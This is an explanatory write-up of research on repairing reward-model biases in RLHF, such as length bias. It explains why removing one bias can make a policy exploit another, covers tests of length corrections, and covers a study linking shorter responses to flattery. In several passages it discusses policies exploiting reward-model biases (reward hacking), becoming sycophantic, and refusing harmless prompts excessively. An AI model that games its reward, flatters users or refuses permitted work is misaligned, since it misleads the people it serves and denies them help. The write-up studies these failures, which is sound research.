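Removing one bias can strengthen another because spurious features correlate with one another and with quality. A cautious answer usually needs more words than a blunt one, so a penalty on length discourages hedging. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty does not correct this.

A small example, in the setting that Lamparth and colleagues use for their proofs, shows how this works. The numbers are not from the paper. Take a starting policy whose responses vary in length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.6 with accuracy, while confidence and accuracy are unrelated. Only accuracy matters to users, but the reward model's score is

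r = length + 0.5 × confidence + accuracy

If the features are normally distributed and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy has strength β = 1, the best policy shifts each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the score. The repair removes the length term.

| Reward model | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Shift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.35 | 0 | 1.6 |
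| Length term removed | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With the original reward model, favoring length lowers confidence by 0.5 and favoring confidence raises it by 0.5, so confidence does not change. Correcting the length bias removes only the decrease, so confidence rises by 0.5. The correction also removes the 0.6 gain in accuracy that came as a by-product of longer responses.

Lamparth and colleagues describe optimization pressure as moving from length to confidence, but in this example the reward model's weight on confidence never changes. Even if that weight were zero, confidence would rise by 0.5, from 0.5 below its starting level back to that level, which would hardly be a new bias. A rise in confidence after a repair therefore does not by itself show that the policy is exploiting the reward model's bias toward confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this directly in the GRPO experiment,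 but they suggest comparing equally long responses to the same prompt to see whether the reward model scores the confident ones higher.

Most of the accuracy loss in the example occurs simply because scores vary less without the length term, and the policy therefore moves less far from its starting point. If a developer scaled up the repaired scores until the policy moved as far as before, accuracy would shift by 1.54, almost the original 1.6, and confidence by 0.77. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a repair, which would help separate the two effects.

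### Fixed responses and the policy's own

Suppose a developer checks this repair on a fixed set of responses in which length, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. The reward model now ranks the more accurate response higher in 85% of pairs, up from 73%, and no longer relies on length. This test makes the repair look like a clear success, even though the trained policy becomes less accurate and more confident.

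The result for the policy depends on how the features correlate in its own responses. Lamparth and colleagues classify outcomes by whether true quality improves and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. In the next table, only the starting policy varies, while the reward model and repair stay the same.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
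|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.6 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

If another spurious feature changes while quality stays the same, they call the substitution neutral. They count the GRPO result at λ = 8 as harmful, which requires treating TriviaQA accuracy as true quality. With MMLU as the measure, the same result would be neutral.

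The classification counts a change in either direction, so "substitution" can include cases where the other bias gets weaker. In the paper's proof, for example, the policy's shift in the second spurious feature falls from 1.5 to 1. The proof does not depend on counting such decreases, because reversing the sign of one correlation, as in the table above, makes the other bias stronger.

### Why no score on fixed responses is enough

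The argument has four steps:

1. A score on fixed responses can use only what is known about those responses: their features, their true quality, and the reward model's scores before and after the repair.
2. The trained policy also depends on the starting policy, because the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by exp(r/β).
3. One can therefore change the starting policy without changing anything about the fixed responses.
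4. With the same reward model and repair, different starting policies lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection.

Any score computed from the fixed responses is the same in all four cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Adding a flattery category to a benchmark or knowing the true quality of every response would not change this.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common, so benchmark scores can still be useful predictors, as RewardBench 2 scores are for best-of-N. The proof also assumes that the fixed responses don't come from the starting policy. If they are samples from that policy and β is known, a developer can estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each response by exp(r/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to responses that the starting policy almost never generates.

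The choice of fixed responses can also change the repair. In one of the paper's simulations, the score depended nonlinearly on length. Using responses of average length, the team estimated the reward model's reliance on length at 1.0, and removing that amount lowered true quality by 0.10. Using a set whose responses were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, they estimated it at −1.4. Removing that amount made the reward model favor length more, and true quality rose by 0.14.

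A second theorem states that it is sufficient to measure the change in true quality and in every other spurious feature between the responses of policies trained with the original and the repaired reward model. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. They are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of spurious features or a perfect measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a real test can only rule out substitution among the features it measures.

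They recommend testing the repaired reward model with best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement-learning run, using at least two starting policies of different origins and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, the developer should also try weaker versions of the repair. If quality improves at half strength, the full repair went too far. If no strength helps, the repair has probably removed useful information.

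These checks would still miss some problems, such as a policy becoming overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones while its average confidence stays the same. The theory also treats each response as a single reply to a single prompt, so it doesn't cover an agent whose early actions affect what it sees later.

### Two length corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on five reward models: the length probe from Fein and colleagues, and the calibration that subtracts a dataset-wide length trend. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and each reward model picked one response per prompt before correction and one after. The correlations below are between score and length among responses to the same prompt. The win rates are adjusted for length and compare the corrected model's choices with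 the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, probe | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, probe | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
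| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The calibration works well across prompts, but within a prompt it made three of the four newer models rely more on length, in favor of shorter responses. On grade-school math questions, it instead left all five models favoring longer solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2's accuracy at choosing a correct solution on these questions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

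The remaining correlation with length does not predict the win rate well, either. Among the newer models, the probe brought the correlation closest to zero for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, but that model had the lowest win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest bias toward short responses after calibration, yet its choices still improved slightly. These results support testing a repaired reward model on the responses it selects. They are not evidence that one bias replaced another, because the team did not measure confidence or flattery in those responses.

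### Length and flattery

To see whether length and flattery are linked, Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labeled 39% of the responses as endorsing what the poster had done.

Endorsing responses were on average 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), perhaps because disagreeing takes more explanation. A length penalty could therefore favor flattery. However, when the researchers instead used a yes-or-no verdict that each model had given separately, they found no reliable link with length.

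The study covers only what language models write, not how reward models score it. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy did not increase significantly as responses got shorter, but that test measured whether the policy abandoned a correct answer, which is a different kind of flattery. In some settings, verbosity and flattery may instead increase together. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training a policy to exploit either one increased both.

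### Thirty published repairs

None of the 30 papers on reducing bias that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports all the evidence that their second theorem requires. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from their own best-of-N tests. Another twelve report better policies but do not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen do not isolate how reducing the bias affects the policy's quality.

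The repairs may still have worked, but confirming that would require measuring every spurious feature, since a single bad result can establish failure. Many of the papers tried to reduce length bias, but none measured confidence in the policy's responses.

When papers did track another feature, the changes were sometimes small. Best-of-N selection with Crome, the method that trains on rewritten answers, raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Miao and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger hint of substitution. They used PPO with a length penalty on three language models, but the policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. However, they showed this through examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

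Training policies for every proposed repair takes a lot of compute, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studies how to predict the result in advance. A published replication of the GRPO experiment with other reward models and gentler penalties is hard to find.

### The same problem in image classification

Researchers had already found a similar effect in image classifiers. Suppose most training photos of taxis show a city street with a traffic light. A developer who labels the backgrounds can train the classifier not to rely on them, but the traffic light still predicts the taxi label, so the classifier may rely on it more. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one labeled shortcut increased reliance on an unlabeled one. According to Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy did improve on images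 that lacked both shortcuts.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a more hopeful result for training on images with edits that should not change the correct label, such as putting the same object on a new background. In a simplified linear model, worst-group accuracy never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts, although accuracy on individual groups can fall. Experiments with deep networks on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern.

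The guarantee holds only if the edits are valid. If the training data contain no noise, one bad edit that passes the check can make the linear classifier give no weight to the real evidence. Counterfactual pairs and ties for reward models carry a similar risk when an edit changes quality as well as style. Alavi's result also concerns image groups that stay the same after the repair, whereas a policy shifts toward the responses the repaired reward model scores highest.
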